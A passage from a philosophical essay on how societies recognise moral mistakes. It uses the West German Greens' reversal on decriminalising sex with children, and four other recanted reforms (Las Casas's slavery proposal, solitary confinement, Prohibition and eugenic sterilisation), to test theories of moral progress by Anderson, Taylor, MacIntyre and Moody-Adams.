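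Anderson's work suggests another check, which is to look at who has power within the relationship a demand concerns, and not just at the power the state has over a group. The Greens saw paedophiles as an oppressed group because the police and the courts had power over them. But the demand was about what adults could do to children, and adults had the power in that relationship. Anyone who looked at this would have had a reason to distrust the activists' account of the relationship.

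Her theory also fits the way the reversal happened. The argument about consent was available in 1979, but it changed few votes until women had enough power in the party to insist on it. The fit is imperfect because, on this question, the women were largely arguing on behalf of children, who still had no part in the debate.

### Who speaks for those who cannot speak for themselves

Many of the reformers would have denied that anyone was missing from the conversation. They believed they were speaking for children, whom parents and clergy had been silencing for centuries. Kitcher has to allow representatives, since some people cannot take part, but then somebody must decide who represents whom.

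Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, asks who should take part in Kitcher's conversation and what role experts should have. She also sees a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. The West German case shows how serious these difficulties can be. Men who wanted to have sex with children had a stake in the law, so a rule of including everyone would let them in. Requiring real sympathy for the other people affected would exclude them, but their fellow delegates could not know whether their sympathy was real. Kentler, the expert the party consulted, was himself an abuser.

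Asking the children would not have been enough. A child who depends on an adult may say whatever the adult wants to hear. At the Berlin trial Homann described, supporters of the accused sat among the boys waiting to testify. A child may also not know enough to describe what is happening, or to see that anything is wrong.

Adults who were abused as children are better placed to speak, because they no longer depend on the abuser and can describe what they did not understand at the time. West Germany had many such people in 1980, but they were unlikely to come forward unasked at a party congress. Marco came forward only after reading about Kentler in 2017. If the people running a procedure wait for survivors to complain, they may therefore wait for decades, so they would have to seek survivors out.

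A conflict-of-interest rule would also help. It would bar anyone who stands to gain from a reform from representing the people the reform would harm. Courts follow a similar rule when they appoint an independent guardian for a child whose parents are in dispute. The rule doesn't depend on any view of sexual ethics. It would have disqualified the paedophile activists at once, but not Kentler, because the delegates did not know what he stood to gain. Someone would have had to check the experts' independence as well as their credentials.

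None of this settles who counts as affected. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* concedes in a note that drawing this boundary is tricky for Kitcher. It was easy for the Greens, because everyone agreed that children's interests counted. In a dispute about abortion or meat, much of the disagreement is about whether a fetus or a pig counts. One side will want to appoint a representative, and the other will think there is nobody to represent. They can't settle this through the conversation, because they need the answer to decide who takes part in it.

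Future generations pose a different problem. Nearly everyone agrees that they will count, but a decision made now may shape their values. Their representative could ask whether they would approve of the decision, but if the decision itself leads them to approve, the answer is yes whether or not it was a mistake.

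## The view that progress is judged by comparing the old outlook with the new

Defenders of a transition test ask which outlook can better explain the other's errors, not whether people approve of the change. They hold that we can recognise progress by showing that the change removed a mistake, without a neutral standard for scoring both outlooks.

### Taylor's arguments from a transition

In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), the philosopher Charles Taylor starts from a common reason for despairing of moral argument. People assume that settling a dispute requires "criteria", considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show who is right. Deep moral disputes seem to lack such criteria, because one side rejects any consideration strong enough to decide the question.

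Taylor thinks a moral argument can start from what a particular opponent already believes, and doesn't have to prove its conclusion to everyone from the ground up. He calls this arguing ad hominem, though he doesn't mean attacking the opponent's character. He points out that even the Nazis did not claim that killing human beings was no problem. They claimed that their victims were not really of the same species, or had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger. To refute them, one only has to show that these excuses are false, not prove that killing is wrong.

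Such arguments also establish less than a proof does. A football team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents, so the comparison depends on a separate score for each side. Taylor thinks people can sometimes compare outlooks without scoring them separately. They can learn that a new outlook is less mistaken than the old one without knowing that it is right, and they may later find a third that is better than both.

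He describes three ways of doing this. One is to explain the difficulties that the old outlook ran into. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves unless something keeps moving it, so they looked in vain for whatever pushed a cannonball along after it left the cannon. Galileo and his successors held that a moving body's continued motion needs no explanation. This gave them a better account of cannonballs and showed why the Aristotelians had been stuck. The Aristotelians could not explain Galileo's theory as the result of a similar mistake.

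Another way to compare the two outlooks is to point to a success that holders of the old one cannot explain. Many scholars before Galileo thought science should reveal the meaningful order of the universe and people's place in it, so by their standards a useful invention proved very little. But they also knew that someone who can get things done understands something. They expected this humbler, practical knowledge to remain limited, and they could not explain why it grew enormously.

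Taylor sees something similar in the decline of gruesome public executions. People in the eighteenth century already thought pain was bad. But they also thought that a terrible crime upset an order that included human society, and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. Once people stopped believing in that order, they no longer had a reason that outweighed the pain. Taylor admits that other causes contributed, and that shared starting points are much harder to establish in morality than in science.

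People can also sometimes see directly that a change has removed an error. Taylor imagines walking into a classroom and seeming to see a pink elephant. He looks again carefully and finds that it is really there. Although a pink elephant is very unlikely, he trusts the second look more than the first because looking carefully is a way of correcting mistakes.

Taylor's moral example is Pete, who screams at his parents, is arrogant towards his younger siblings and constantly feels cheated. Pete comes to see that he has been tacitly assuming that the eldest child is owed more. He would never have agreed to such a principle, and he gives it up once he recognises it. Taylor thinks Pete can be confident he has grown morally, because he could not have kept his old belief once he saw what it was. A friend or a social worker could have helped by suggesting this interpretation, and Taylor considers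 this the most common kind of moral reasoning in everyday life.

The feeling that a confusion has lifted is weak evidence of progress, however. Converts to a cult often have it, and the West German reformers believed they had freed themselves from an inherited taboo. Pete's case suggests a better check, which is to state the hidden assumption, ask whether the person accepts it, and see whether the disputed view survives without it.

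### MacIntyre on crises in a tradition

Taylor took much of this from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whose essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* was first published in 1977. It opens with ordinary people who discover that they have badly misunderstood their own lives, such as a man who is suddenly fired by employers he thought valued him highly. He needs to know what they really thought of him and how he misread them for so long.

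MacIntyre sets two conditions for resolving such a crisis, in a passage that Corfield quotes in *More about MacIntyre* (2006). The new account must explain how the person could intelligibly have held the old beliefs and how those beliefs could have been so misleading. If the fired man concludes only that he was a fool, he hasn't met the first condition.

MacIntyre thinks philosophers have too often been like Jane Austen's Emma, who discovers that she has misjudged her friend Harriet's social position and adopts Mr Knightley's view of it. Nothing in the novel suggests that his view might be challenged in turn. MacIntyre holds that people can claim only to have "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far", and that their idea of what makes an account the best may also change. This concession revives the self-correction problem, because a society whose values had drifted might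 also have changed its standards for a good explanation.

MacIntyre applies the same idea to whole traditions of thought. The members of a tradition may find that, by their own standards, they can no longer solve problems that matter to them. Finding a solution counts in the tradition's favour. In his later book *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*, he adds that the solution must also explain why the tradition had been stuck and keep enough of its shared beliefs to be a continuation of it.

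If members of a tradition fail to solve one of its problems, members of a rival tradition may be able to solve it and explain the failure. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) argues, in discussing religious conversion, that moving to the rival is then a gain in understanding rather than an irrational leap. People in the failing tradition don't have to adopt the rival's values first, because they can see the failure by their own standards. This resembles Jaeggi's idea of learning from crises, but MacIntyre puts more weight on who can explain the failure.

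### Moody-Adams on deepening a concept

Arguments of this kind need some common ground between the old outlook and the new, and Michele Moody-Adams offers a reason to expect it. She holds that moral progress consists in a deeper grasp of concepts people already have, so reformers interpret moral ideas rather than invent them. The blog post *Is there such a thing as moral progress?* (2019) gives her example that the ideal of equality always implied that women and slaves deserved equal treatment, and that Aristotle could have seen this if he had thought harder about it.

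She also holds that progress is local. People can say that a society has become more equal, relative to some conception of equality, but not that it has become better overall. Albersmeier (2022) notes in *The Concept of Moral Progress* that philosophers disagree about whether an improvement in one part of morality still counts as progress if it makes another part worse.

The blog post describes local progress as a concept coming to cover more cases, as when more people gain the right to vote. The case of the West German reformers shows why this is misleading. They applied the concept of self-determination to more people but understood it less well than their critics, who asked what it takes to decide for oneself and so came to apply the concept to fewer cases.

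A better sign of a deeper understanding is that it explains cases on which people already agree. The idea that consent requires understanding and the power to refuse explains why the law should leave two grown men alone, why sex against someone's will is rape even without brute force, and why a person in authority can abuse someone who doesn't resist. If consent requires only the absence of force, the last case needs a special exception, which the reformers included in their 1980 draft.

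Moody-Adams's approach is less helpful when two concepts conflict. People have gained sexual liberty partly by giving up the ideal of sexual purity, and they cannot call this progress just because they understand liberty better. According to the blog post, people might settle such conflicts by ranking the basic values, but they probably cannot always do so, and some conflicts may come down to arbitrary preference. A defender of the transition test might argue that purity once mattered so much because sex carried greater risks of disease and unwanted pregnancy. But someone who values purity as a duty to God would not recognise this as their reason.

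### Stokes's four requirements

Stokes allows for sharper breaks in moral thinking than Moody-Adams does. He sets four requirements for an account of moral progress. It must let people judge that progress has occurred. It must not portray progress as an ever closer match with moral facts that lie outside history. It must allow for people revising their beliefs. Finally, it must not be "disobligating", which means accepting it must not weaken people's sense that morality binds them now.

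The last requirement is hard to meet while allowing for revision. Someone who expects her grandchildren to reject one of her moral beliefs may wonder why she should make sacrifices for it. Stokes thinks that the American pragmatist Richard Rorty meets the other three requirements but fails this one, because his account deprives moral beliefs of their categorical force, the sense that a duty binds people whatever they want. If the wrongness of torture is only part of how people here and now have learned to talk, a guard ordered to torture a prisoner could decide to talk differently.

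Stokes finds a better account in the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup, who believed in an unchanging "ethical demand" to act for the sake of another person whose welfare is in one's hands. Changing social norms determine what this involves in practice. Adult children, for example, might once have met the demand by taking an ageing parent into their home, and might now meet it by paying for good care. The demand gives people a fixed standard, but it is itself a moral claim, so anyone who measures progress by it is using a substantive test.

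A belief can be provisional and still not be optional, so MacIntyre's "best account so far" is stronger than Rorty's view, though it may sound just as weak. Doctors expect medicine to improve, but that doesn't entitle them to withhold the best treatment they have. Taylor also distinguishes between kinds of goals. If he stops wanting a strawberry ice cream, he has no reason to get one. Other goals are ones people could not give up without showing themselves to be insensitive or morally perverse, and he argues that nobody can make sense of their own life without such goals. For the same reason, he rejects Mill's appeal to what experienced judges prefer, since a smoker's inability to stop wanting cigarettes doesn't mean that he ought to smoke.

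### The West German case in both directions

The Greens who came to reject the demand could explain why their party had accepted it. The demand looked like the next application of a principle that had been rightly applied to adult homosexuality, but the reformers had mistaken the absence of force for consent. This explanation meets both of MacIntyre's conditions because it shows why people found the demand plausible and where they went wrong. It also lets the Greens keep the part of the reform that was right.

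The reformers thought their critics were sexually repressed, and that panic about the contact did children more harm than the contact itself. This had some basis, since many conservatives did object to sexual freedom in general and adults' horror could hurt children.

But repression was a poor explanation of the views of Schwarzer and Amendt, who both wanted more sexual freedom. If the Green women had objected because they feared sex, they would probably have objected to sex between men too, yet they wanted to repeal section 175 and keep the laws that protected children. A reformer could reply that the women's repression was unconscious, but then nothing a critic said or did could count against the explanation. It would fit a critic with excellent reasons as well as one with none.

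The check suggested by Pete's case gives opposite results for the two sides. The reformers attributed the old sexual morality to their critics, but Schwarzer openly rejected that morality and her objection still stood. The critics had found that the reformers' demand depended on assuming that a child who does not resist has consented. Without that assumption, the reformers could no longer have argued from self-determination.

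The explanations also led to different expectations about harm. If the harm came mainly from other people's horror, the boys in Kentler's placements should have been largely spared, because the welfare authorities had approved the arrangement. But survivors described serious harm. Boys in foster care have often had hard lives already, so this isn't a clean test, but the survivors' accounts are the opposite of what the reformers' explanation predicts.

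None of this shows that the Greens' later outlook was better than the conservatism of Gruhl's group, because Taylor's arguments compare two outlooks and don't assess a third. A conservative could say that abandoning traditional sexual morality led to the whole episode, and he had been right about the demand when many experts were wrong. But if the demand followed from giving up that morality, people would have had to return to that morality to reject the demand, and the Greens rejected it without doing so. The conservative also has to explain why sex between two willing men is wrong when it has no victim comparable to an abused child.

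### Whether every outlook can explain its rivals away

The transition test would be too easy to pass if it required only an explanation of the rivals' errors, because a clever believer in almost anything can explain why other people disagree. Some Marxists have blamed class interest, some Freudians resistance, and some Christians sin.

The West German comparison suggests some ways to tell these explanations apart. A good explanation makes a claim about the rivals that could turn out to be false, and it relies as far as possible on facts they would admit. It also has to identify a mistake in their reasoning, not just a motive, since people who fear something may be right that it is dangerous.

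A deeper objection, which Levy makes in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, is that all the evidence Taylor's transition argument can produce is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. A relativist could accept everything said above about the Greens and add that it shows an improvement only by standards both sides happened to hold. Taylor also appeals to constants of human life, such as the link between understanding something and being able to use it. Levy thinks this appeal may work for Taylor's own example but cannot be generalised.

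This seems right, and Taylor concedes that nothing guarantees in advance that relativism is false. But it matters less in practice than it may seem. Someone who already cares whether children are harmed and whether people can refuse sex has been given good reasons to think the demand was a mistake. The argument fails only for people who care about neither, and they are much rarer than people who care about both but have drawn the wrong conclusion.

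### Whether the victors write the account

The winners of a moral dispute usually write the textbooks, and they may present the losers' arguments as weaker than they were. Taylor asks a similar question about science, whether Galileo's opponents were shown to be wrong or simply died off.

The losers sometimes write influential histories too. After the American Civil War, former Confederates spread the story that the South had not fought for slavery. But several southern states had published their reasons for leaving the Union, and slavery was central to them. Historians can check the winners' accounts in the same way, against what people wrote before they knew who would win. The Göttingen researchers did this with old party records, and criticised the Greens even though the party had commissioned their study. Some of the reformers were also still alive to defend themselves.

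Old records can't correct every bias, because the people a society ignores leave few records. The reformers left articles, motions and draft programmes, but the children left almost nothing from the time. Without the survivors who came forward decades later, an honest historian could have explained the reformers' reasons fully but said very little about what was wrong with them.

### Whether old and new outlooks can be compared at all

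Some changes may alter moral concepts so deeply that the old and new outlooks no longer share enough to be compared. In their survey of moral revolutions, Klenk and colleagues trace this idea to Parsons, who in 1974 borrowed from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. She distinguished moral reform, which takes place within a shared framework, from moral revolution, in which an incompatible framework replaces it. Robert Baker adds that revolutionaries typically justify the new framework by criteria that cannot be measured against those of the old one, and if he is right, each framework meets its own criteria but fails the other's.

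Other philosophers use similar language for something weaker. Kwame Anthony Appiah says that after a moral revolution people look back and wonder, "What were we thinking?" Klenk and colleagues point out that people can find past behaviour hard to understand without having acquired new concepts or criteria. Adults may be baffled by what they did at fifteen, for example, even though they knew at the time that it was unkind.

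Philosophers also dispute how far the comparison with science holds. Palmer and Schagrin objected in 1978 that morality has nothing like the scientific anomalies that build up into a crisis and bring down a theory. If they were right, MacIntyre's account would apply to few moral changes. Nigel Pleasants replies that their idea of normal science was too strict, and that the moral practice ordinary people share can serve as the equivalent of a scientific framework. The reformers' exception for dependent relationships looks much like an anomaly, though hardly anyone in the party treated it as one at the time.

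MacIntyre gives an example in which the two sides seem to lack a common measure. In Ireland in 1700, the native Irish called one place Doire Colmcille, St Columba's oak grove, and the English settlers called it Londonderry. The settlers thought unowned land was available to acquire. The Irish thought such land was unowned because nobody could own it, so they saw what the settlers called acquisition as illegitimate seizure. Corfield explains that MacIntyre doesn't think modern languages solve the problem. Although these languages let people describe both positions, their speakers share too few background beliefs to decide between them.

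MacIntyre argues against Kuhn's idea that rival frameworks are completely incomparable, and Taylor suggests how people might come to compare them. He discusses Berber tribesmen who believe that family honour may oblige them to kill a kinswoman who has lost her chastity. Reading Mill to them would be useless. But a man who learns that other peoples define honour differently, and who wants his own honour to be consistent with what God demands, can begin to ask what true honour requires. Taylor admits that it may take more than argument to bring someone to see his own society as one among many, but he counts seeing it that way as a gain in understanding, even if it makes the person unhappier.

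The end of Aztec human sacrifice is the hardest case for the transition test. Taylor says that modern people have almost no understanding of the place of human sacrifice in Aztec life. If so, they cannot meet MacIntyre's condition of making the old belief intelligible, and they cannot use the transition test to call the end of the practice progress. Yet few people would hesitate to call it progress. Their confidence must come from something other than the test, most likely the simple belief that the victims should have been allowed to live.

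## Where the correction came from in four other reforms

Moody-Adams argues that people can find their moral mistakes by thinking harder about concepts they already have, while Anderson argues that the powerful seldom do so until somebody challenges them. The West German case gave some support to both views.

People who say that correction has to come from outside a moral framework may mean that reformers must accept a new standard they would once have rejected, or only that reformers need information from other people that counts against the reform by the standard they already had. A prisoner who tells a humane reformer that solitary cells drive men mad is providing information. Moody-Adams can accept that people often need information from others to apply their own concepts. It would be a bigger problem for her view if they usually needed a new standard.

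### Las Casas and the enslavement of Africans

Bartolomé de las Casas was a Spanish colonist in the Caribbean who became a priest and the most famous defender of the Indians. The Taínos, the islands' native people, were dying in huge numbers, and he blamed the colonists who overworked them. Christian thinkers of the time allowed people to enslave captives taken in a just war. Las Casas argued that the Spanish wars of conquest were unjust, so the colonists had no right to their Indian slaves.

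Las Casas wanted to free the Indians without ruining the colonists. In 1516 he proposed compensating them by letting them hold "Negro and white slaves" from Castile, as quoted in *Parenthesis*, an online set of extracts from his writings. Between 1517 and 1519, according to Christian History Institute's *Transatlantic tragedy*, he urged the young King Charles's advisers to license the import of slaves directly from Spain or Africa. Clayton's modern biography, *Bartolomé de las Casas*, counts him among the first to recommend this, but not the first.

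Las Casas told the story in the third person in his *History of the Indies*. In a chapter that John-Charles Duffy has translated as *How the slave trade from Africa to the Americas began*, he says that some colonists promised to give up their Indians if he got them a licence for a dozen Africans. The king's council allowed 4,000 slaves for Hispaniola, Puerto Rico, Cuba and Jamaica, and many more licences followed, but the Indians never got their freedom. Each water-driven sugar mill needed at least 80 slaves, and the king's revenue grew with the number of mills. Las Casas believed that traders eventually brought over 30,000 Africans to Hispaniola and more than 100,000 to all the Indies.

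He regretted his advice partly because the plan had failed, but mainly because he had wrongly assumed that the Africans were lawful captives, a reason that would have held even if the plan had worked. He later found out that the Portuguese were plundering Guinea for slaves, and came to think that Spanish demand was causing more raids and wars. He therefore judged the Africans' captivity "as unjust as that of the Indians". He feared that neither his ignorance nor his good intentions would excuse him before God.

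Las Casas, then, needed new facts but no new standard. In *A Comparison of the Voices of the Spanish Bartolomé de Las Casas*, Orique finds that Las Casas and Fernando Oliveira, a Portuguese priest who condemned the wars that supplied the slave trade in West Africa, both relied on the principles of just war. When Las Casas condemned the enslavement of Africans, he was applying to them the principles he had long applied to the Indians. This is close to what Moody-Adams would expect. It is less encouraging that he hadn't asked how the Africans had been captured before he gave his advice, since he would certainly have wanted to know how a Spaniard in Cuba had come by his captives.

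He doesn't mention asking any Africans, either. He reports that many of them died from the work in the mills, and that they ran away in groups and rose against the Spanish when they could. But he describes the danger from these revolts as one more plague on the island.

How long Las Casas took to change his mind is unclear. *Parenthesis* dates his confession to the late 1520s and says he repented "soon", while Duffy says "later". The figure of 100,000 Africans suggests a much later date, and he was still working on the *History* around 1560, so he probably wrote the passage closer to forty years after his advice than ten. Few people could read it until the *History* was first printed in 1875, after the Atlantic slave trade had ended.

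### Solitary confinement in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's prison reformers also set out to end a cruelty. Eighteenth-century courts hanged, flogged and mutilated offenders, and an article in American Heritage describes Quakers as the only significant religious group in America that could not reconcile such punishments with its Christian beliefs. In the 1780s the state tried public labour instead, and convicts known as "wheelbarrow men" cleaned Philadelphia's streets. According to the Public Domain Review's *The Silent Treatment*, the physician Benjamin Rush saw a group of them sweeping his street, offered them a drink and talked to them. He had these men in mind in 1787 when he spoke against public punishment at Benjamin Franklin's house.

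Friends General Conference's *Reforming the Modern Prison System With Quaker Values in Mind* (2024) explains that Quakers proposed solitary confinement as an alternative to the death penalty. A prisoner alone in a cell would have time to repent and would be spared hanging and whipping. Philadelphia's Walnut Street Jail gained 16 solitary cells for "hardened criminals" in 1790, according to FCNL's *Quakers Know Prisons Inside Out* (2016). Other reforms of the time were plainly good, such as separating women from men and paying jailers a regular salary. Eastern State Penitentiary, which opened in 1829, was the first prison built entirely for solitary confinement, and Quakers largely led its design and operation.

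Charles Dickens visited Eastern State in 1842. Tricycle's *The Prison & The American Imagination* quotes his judgement that tampering with the brain in this way was "immeasurably worse than any torture of the body". Dickens believed that the designers meant well, and that people overlooked the harm because it left no visible wounds. He was arguing from the reformers' own principle that punishment should not be cruel. They had assumed that a punishment was humane if it involved no whipping, much as the West Germans later assumed that contact was consensual if it involved no force.

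Some Quakers saw the problem before Dickens did. Friends General Conference reports that by 1838 several prominent Quakers were speaking out about the lasting psychological effects on prisoners. But Quakers no longer fully controlled the system they had started, and Pennsylvania did not officially abandon it until 1913.

Facts about the consequences had more effect in New York. An article in Time says that so many prisoners died or went insane in solitary cells that Auburn Prison introduced hard labour in 1825. Men there slept alone but worked together by day in enforced silence, and prison authorities elsewhere mostly preferred this arrangement. They may have had reasons other than kindness, since prisoners who work together can earn a prison more money. The cruelty also continued. In *An American Resolution*, Meskell describes an 1867 survey of American prisons by Enoch Wines and Theodore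 Dwight, who found corruption and abuse comparable to what the English reformer John Howard had reported almost a century earlier.

In 1971 a working party of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, published the most sweeping Quaker rejection of prison reform, *Struggle for Justice*. The New York Review of Books quotes its conclusion that, after a century or more of failure, the "reformist prescription is bankrupt". The working party rejected much more than solitary cells, including proposals for more judges and experts, better education and therapy in prison, and better-paid staff. It thought most of the reforms then under discussion would make matters worse.

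The committee had learned about prisons at first hand. *The Problem With Prisons* (Greenberg, 1970) traces its concern to the imprisonment of early Quakers for their beliefs, and adds that some of the committee's staff had recently been to jail. The committee had also run halfway houses and visited prisoners since 1947. Rush had talked to prisoners too, but the wheelbarrow men could tell him only what was wrong with public labour, because they knew nothing about spending years alone in a cell.

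*Struggle for Justice* is a recantation only in a loose sense, because everyone who had planned the first penitentiaries was long dead when it was written. It is easier to admit a predecessor's mistake than one's own.

### Rockefeller and Prohibition

John D. Rockefeller Jr. supported Prohibition and lived to see it fail. He was an heir to the Standard Oil fortune and a lifelong teetotaller, and many Protestants shared his belief that drink ruined families. The minister Harry Emerson Fosdick recalls in *The Prohibition Question* that clergymen with no special hatred of liquor found that saloons undermined all their work, for example by luring boys in with free drinks.

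As a student, Rockefeller reduced drinking at class parties by persuasion rather than a ban. Dighe's *Reversal of Fortune* describes how Rockefeller and his father came to support a national ban. The family gave the Anti-Saloon League, the main campaign group, $128,898 in 1918, while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Eighteenth Amendment. In the first four years after ratification in 1919, the family gave the League nearly as much as in the previous twenty. Some of the family's earlier gifts also served its business interests. During and after a violent strike at their mining company in Colorado, the Rockefellers funded a campaign to ban alcohol in the state, partly because they expected sober miners to be more orderly.

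Rockefeller lost faith in the ban slowly. In 1926 he refused to testify to Congress because he thought nobody had enough accurate information to judge whether drinking and crime had gone up or down. He had commissioned a study to find out, but it took no position even on whether crime had risen. Also in 1926, his adviser Raymond Fosdick, the minister's brother, told him that the League was publishing doctored statistics, and Rockefeller made his last gift to it. He also saw that his daughter enjoyed bootleg liquor, that his son Winthrop had learned to drink at Yale, and that the site of Rockefeller Center was full of speakeasies, the illegal bars that had replaced the saloons.

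People outside his circle also complained. A federal commission reported in 1931 that many workers thought the law was meant only for them, since the rich could still buy good liquor while workers could no longer afford decent beer. Dighe thinks Rockefeller must have taken this seriously, because he employed thousands of unionised builders and wanted a reputation for treating workers well.

In April 1932 he was still saying that nobody knew whether the country was better off. On 7 June the newspapers printed his letter calling for repeal. He wrote in its central passage, reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *The Twenty-First Amendment*, that he had "slowly and reluctantly come to believe" that drinking had increased. He added that there were perhaps two or three speakeasies for every old saloon, that crime had reached an unprecedented level and that people respected all laws less.

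Rockefeller was probably wrong about drinking. Dighe cites later research estimating that Americans drank less under Prohibition than before it, though many people at the time shared Rockefeller's impression. Supporters of the ban had exaggerated in the other direction. According to a history of repeal in the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy, the economist Irving Fisher put consumption at no more than 10 to 16 per cent of its earlier level and credited Prohibition with adding $6 billion to national income. Rockefeller's case also rested on crime and open contempt for the law, which were easier to see than changes in drinking.

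Politics affected the timing. Dighe suggests that Rockefeller cared about his family's place in history and wanted to break with Prohibition once he expected it to end in failure and repeal. Rockefeller wrote the letter to support a resolution that Nicholas Murray Butler, president of Columbia University, was about to put to the Republican convention. The Spectator's *A Blow for Prohibition* (1932) predicted that the Democrats were certain to come out against the ban.

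Rockefeller kept his original aim. He commissioned a study of how states could regulate alcohol after repeal. In his foreword, quoted by the Center for Alcohol Policy, he warned that without careful plans "the old evils" could easily return. In 1936 he wrote that force cannot make people good, which was close to the view he had started with as a student.

Others had a deeper objection to Prohibition. Gillman and colleagues excerpt the state conventions that ratified repeal in 1933, where a Virginia delegate celebrated "another escape from the embrace of the moral constrictor". He would presumably have opposed the ban even if it had cut drinking without increasing crime. Rockefeller would have had little to take back if the ban had worked that way, because he mostly recanted a prediction about its effects.

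### Goddard and eugenic sterilisation

Supporters of eugenic sterilisation appealed to public welfare. When the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes explicitly extended the accepted principle behind compulsory vaccination to cover sterilisation. Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 Americans under laws like Virginia's. Stubblefield's *Beyond the Pale* (2007) says that the movement aimed to prevent the "degeneration" of the white race, and that its label "feebleminded" linked poverty, ethnic origin and a supposed lack of moral character.

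Much of the science behind the label came from Henry Goddard, a psychologist at a training school in New Jersey, who in 1910 gave the word "moron" its technical meaning. NPR's *It Took a Eugenicist to Come Up With Moron* (2014) describes his research on immigrants. He accepted that half of one group might be feeble-minded, and said scientists should not discard a result because it looked absurd. The next year deportations for feeble-mindedness doubled. Goddard preferred keeping the feeble-minded in institutions to sterilising them, but his claim that the condition was hereditary and incurable could support either policy.

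In 1928 he took back part of this claim, writing, "I fear I have gone over to the enemy." He now thought that the condition of the people he had called morons was "not incurable" and that the feeble-minded did not generally need to live apart in institutions.

Goddard's change of mind came mostly from other scientists' work. According to Gardner Museum's *Henry Herbert Goddard*, a new generation of geneticists began to overturn his ideas about heredity, while anthropologists used culture to explain much of what he had attributed to nature. Goddard deserves some credit for listening, but neither of his two reversals was about sterilisation itself, and they did little to stop it. Eugenicists kept circulating his study of the "Kallikaks", a family in which he claimed to have traced inherited feeble-mindedness, and Nazi propagandists found it useful in the 1930s. The historian Wendy Kline notes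 that American officials began to drop the word "feebleminded" in the same decade. The Census Bureau changed it to "mental defective" in 1932. The new label did not protect the people it described, and some states kept sterilising people until the 1970s.

Official apologies came much later. Virginia's governor apologised in 2002, 78 years after the state passed its sterilisation law, and North Carolina heard testimony from survivors before voting in 2013 to compensate them. The apologies were about more than bad genetics. Most people who condemn forced sterilisation today would condemn it even if Goddard had been right about heredity, because they think people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies. Eugenicists let public welfare override that right, so the later condemnation seems to depend on a new standard.

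Moody-Adams could reply that the eugenicists already claimed this right for themselves, and only had to grant it to people they looked down on. This may be true of many of them, but it is a poor reply to Holmes. He pointed out that the state already asked its best citizens to die in war, and thought it could therefore ask others for a smaller sacrifice. Since he applied his principle to everyone, his critics can't answer him by asking for consistency, and have to argue that public welfare doesn't justify demanding so much.

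### The five cases side by side

The table compares the four reforms with the West German one. It gives two intervals where supporters recanted first and an institution followed much later.

| Reform | Consistency with the principle | Testimony of those harmed | Facts about consequences | Outside pressure | Time from reform to recantation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African slaves to relieve the Indians | Decisive: both captivities were unjust | None that Las Casas mentions | Important: the Indians stayed unfree and slave raids increased | Little sign of any | Between 10 and 45 years, probably nearer 45 |
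| Solitary confinement | Important: cruelty to the mind is still cruelty | Mostly second-hand until the twentieth century | Decisive: madness and deaths | Some, from visitors such as Dickens | 48 years to the Quaker critics (1790–1838), 181 to *Struggle for Justice* (1790–1971) |
| Prohibition | Some: the ban seemed to harm temperance | Some, from workers | Decisive, though partly mistaken | Strong: repeal was becoming likely | 13 years (1919–1932) |
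| Eugenic sterilisation | Little for Goddard, disputed for the apologies | Late, from survivors | Decisive for Goddard | Strong, from rival scientists | 18 years for Goddard (1910–1928), 78 for Virginia (1924–2002) |
| Sexual self-determination applied to children | Decisive, but slow to persuade | Mostly after the party had changed its mind | Important: the reformers lacked reliable data | Strong: women's votes and electoral losses | 9 years to the party's rejection (1980–1989), 34 to its apology (1980–2014) |

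In most of these cases, people came to condemn the reform by a standard its supporters already held. Only the apologies for sterilisation seem clearly to need a different standard. This supports Moody-Adams's view, but very little of the correction came from thinking alone. Las Casas had to find out how the Portuguese got their captives, the Quakers had to see what isolation did to prisoners, and Goddard had rivals with better evidence. The argument about children's consent is perhaps the closest to pure reflection, but even that correction came only once women had votes.

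Testimony from the people harmed was late or second-hand in almost every case. Prohibition is a partial exception, because the people it harmed or annoyed included voters, newspaper readers and the reformers' own children. They had the law repealed in less than fourteen years. Enslaved Africans, prisoners and people in institutions had no comparable power and waited far longer. Anderson's theory would predict this difference. The West German party reversed its position quickly for a case in which the victims were children, but parliament had never enacted the demand, and the women who opposed the demand could outvote its supporters.

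A reformer's change of mind also did not always correct the policy. Las Casas confessed in an unpublished manuscript, the Quaker critics of 1838 no longer ran the prisons, and eugenicists kept using Goddard's old book after he changed his views. Rockefeller had much more influence, partly because repeal was already gaining support.

The intervals only roughly measure how fast people correct mistakes. Counting from the opening of Eastern State in 1829 instead of the first cells in 1790 would cut the Quakers' delay from 48 years to 9. Individuals can recant only while they are alive, but an institution can apologise two centuries later, so averaging the last column would be meaningless.

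### What five chosen cases cannot show

These five cases were chosen because somebody recanted and most people now agree that something went wrong. The comparison therefore can't show how often people discover that a reform was a mistake. If reformers had made 100 serious mistakes, a search for recantations could produce the same table of five cases whether they had recanted five or 95.

The way these cases were selected may also explain the main pattern, that the West German reformers, Las Casas and the Quakers could be answered in their own terms. When a change of values keeps people from seeing that it was a mistake, nobody recants, and the case never gets into a collection like this one. The mistakes that do get in are likely to be ones that people could detect with standards they had kept. These cases therefore don't show that most mistaken reformers could be answered in their own terms.

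Good reforms that people later regretted are also missing. After the American Civil War, some Republicans supported votes for freed slaves but within about ten years lost faith in Reconstruction, the attempt to rebuild the South on a more equal basis. They cited corruption in the new state governments and were under pressure from white voters. In a table, their entries for consequences and outside pressure would look much like Rockefeller's, although most historians now think they abandoned a just cause.

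A better study would start from a list of reforms compiled before the results were known, such as every bill that came before certain legislatures in a given decade, or every resolution of several reform societies. Researchers would record which principle the supporters appealed to, whom they newly applied it to, who spoke for those people and what the supporters predicted. They could then check predictions such as Rockefeller's claim in 1923 that Prohibition would reduce spending on prisons. To limit hindsight, the people recording these details would see only documents from before the decision, with names and places removed where possible, although the few bills as famous as Prohibition would be hard to disguise.

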